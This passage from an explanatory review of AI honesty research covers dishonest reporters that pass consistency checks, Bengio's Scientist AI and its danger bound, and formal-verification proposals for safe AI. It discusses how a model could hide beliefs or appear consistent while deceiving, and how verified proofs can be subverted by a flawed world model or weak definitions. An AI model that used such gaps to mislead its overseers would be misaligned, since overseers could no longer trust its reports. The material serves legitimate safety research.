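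Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always find some way to look consistent, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They say this argument is far from conclusive. Keeping a false story consistent across many cases might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case training that penalizes computation would favour honesty.

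### Separating facts from claims

Scientist AI is an attempt to build the distinction between truth and human opinion into a system from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system that weights all possible theories by how well they explain the data, then averages their predictions to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version.

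Their system would learn only from records with one of two labels. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that someone said something. For example, "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. The statements themselves can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so the strictness is mostly in how the system separates the two kinds. "Red is the best color" has no clear truth value, so it can enter the data only as something a person said.

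A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable a statement $y$ is, given a context $x$ and the whole dataset $D_n$:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior, a starting set of probabilities that favours theories with short descriptions. Most facts never appear in the data with a factual label, so the system needs another way to learn about them. Whenever someone makes a claim, a second component, the Explainer, must propose the truth of that claim as one possible cause of their making it. The Predictor then has to estimate how probable it is that the claim is true.

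Suppose that there is a 90% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal. A guard who sees only the video would write "present" 99% of the time, whether it is there or not. The probability that the guard writes "present" is then 0.99. But the probability that the diamond is there, after the guard has written it, is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = 0.9.$$

The guard's note is not evidence, because the guard would have written it whether or not there had been a theft. A system that imitates guards would write "present" almost every time, while one that answers the factual question would give a 10% chance of theft. If the screen fooled guards only half the time, the note would raise the probability of "present" from 90% to about 95%.

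This works only if the network's factual statement "the diamond is on the pedestal" refers to the diamond rather than to what people would believe about it. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because of what they call semantic anchoring. The same words are used to state the fact and to report what people claim about it, so a single meaning has to fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictory testimony. A hidden second meaning would make the description longer and usually fit the evidence worse.

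That is plausible for facts that leave many traces. It is less plausible for a perfect deception, because the claim "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is present" also stays consistent under translation and paraphrase, and it differs from the truth only where the evidence misleads careful observers. Bengio and colleagues treat their assumptions about meaning as premises that still need testing. They suggest comparing factual and reported versions of the same claim, and checking whether answers survive paraphrase, translation and contradiction. A consistent misreading could pass many of those tests, just as the claim about the careful observer could.

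Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI, although they refer to the 2025 proposal. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers.) Scientist AI doesn't train on an evaluator's verdicts about hidden facts, so it doesn't exactly match their main theorem. Whether it avoids the problem depends on whether its training favors the factual meaning when both meanings fit the data. Its preference for short explanations is meant to achieve this, but that preference resembles the complexity penalty for which Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample.

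Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to reason in explicit statements. The Explainer proposes the statements, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and the system derives its answer from those probabilities. A plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent and increase the training error. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, since the network could hold beliefs that never appear in its statements.

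Their safety argument therefore doesn't require complete honesty. They consider harms that could happen only if the Predictor wrongly called many related actions safe, and they prove that at any point in training

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose the Predictors that training could start from are grouped by their training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply such a share. If the largest share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

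Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because coordinated errors are rare among random ones, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The bound also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so it gives no protection against a hazard the data don't reveal.

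The evidence is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling process must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm, and they haven't verified that current training methods can produce the abilities the system needs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) offers some indirect support. Existing language models violated the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning, but reasoning closed most of the gap, and their estimates stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. This makes it more credible that a network can update its beliefs correctly. However, the researchers could calculate the right probabilities for comparison, so the result doesn't address what the statements refer to.

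### Proofs about an explicit world model

Another approach lets people, rather than training, decide what the symbols mean. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of systems with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings behave, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification. For the vault, the specification could be that $\text{Present}(\text{diamond}, t)$ holds at every $t$. A simple proof would use three premises:

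1. The diamond is there at the start.
2. It can leave only while the door is open.
3. The controller never opens the door.

It follows that the diamond is always there. The proof is about the diamond as the world model represents it, not about what an observer would believe. The argument doesn't use a reporter, so a reporter that simulates people can't mislead anyone here.

But if a thief tunnels through the floor, the diamond is gone and the proof is still valid, because the mistake is in the second premise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantee holds only with respect to the world model. It therefore requires the model to include every relevant effect and, where feasible, to allow for more than could really happen. Allowing for more possibilities makes any guarantee harder to prove. If the designers' model allowed the diamond to leave through any surface, for example,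 they would have to prove that the system protects the floor and walls as well.

This approach limits what an AI can do, but it doesn't bring out what the AI knows. The network that runs the vault might have learned that the floor is weak and might use that in its predictions. If the formal model has no symbol for the floor, the proof would not use this knowledge.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) answers the common objection that nobody could prove anything about such complex systems. It argues that a powerful AI can find the proof, while people need to understand only the specification and the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. The growth of machine-written proofs since 2023 has strengthened this argument. But people still have to read the specification, and theorems mistranslated into formal language show how easily a checked proof can establish the wrong thing.

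The other objection is that nobody can yet define "don't harm humans" formally. *Provably safe systems* replies that much simpler specifications, for example in cybersecurity, would already be valuable. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked guarantee of this narrower kind. The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the AI, but it assumes that all the AI's effects on the outside world pass through the interface the proof describes.

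According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once the behaviours become complex enough. The paper proposes that each action come with its own proof. A system that refuses every action without one would sometimes refuse safe actions, making it less useful but not less safe.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) looks at what can still go wrong after a verifier has accepted a proof of safety. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it accepts only real proofs, and someone has to establish that it is. The definitions must also be adequate, or the theorem may be true without expressing what people mean by safety. If the vault's definition of "diamond" also fits a good glass copy, a thief could swap the diamond for a copy and a flawless verifier could still accept a proof that the diamond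 is there.
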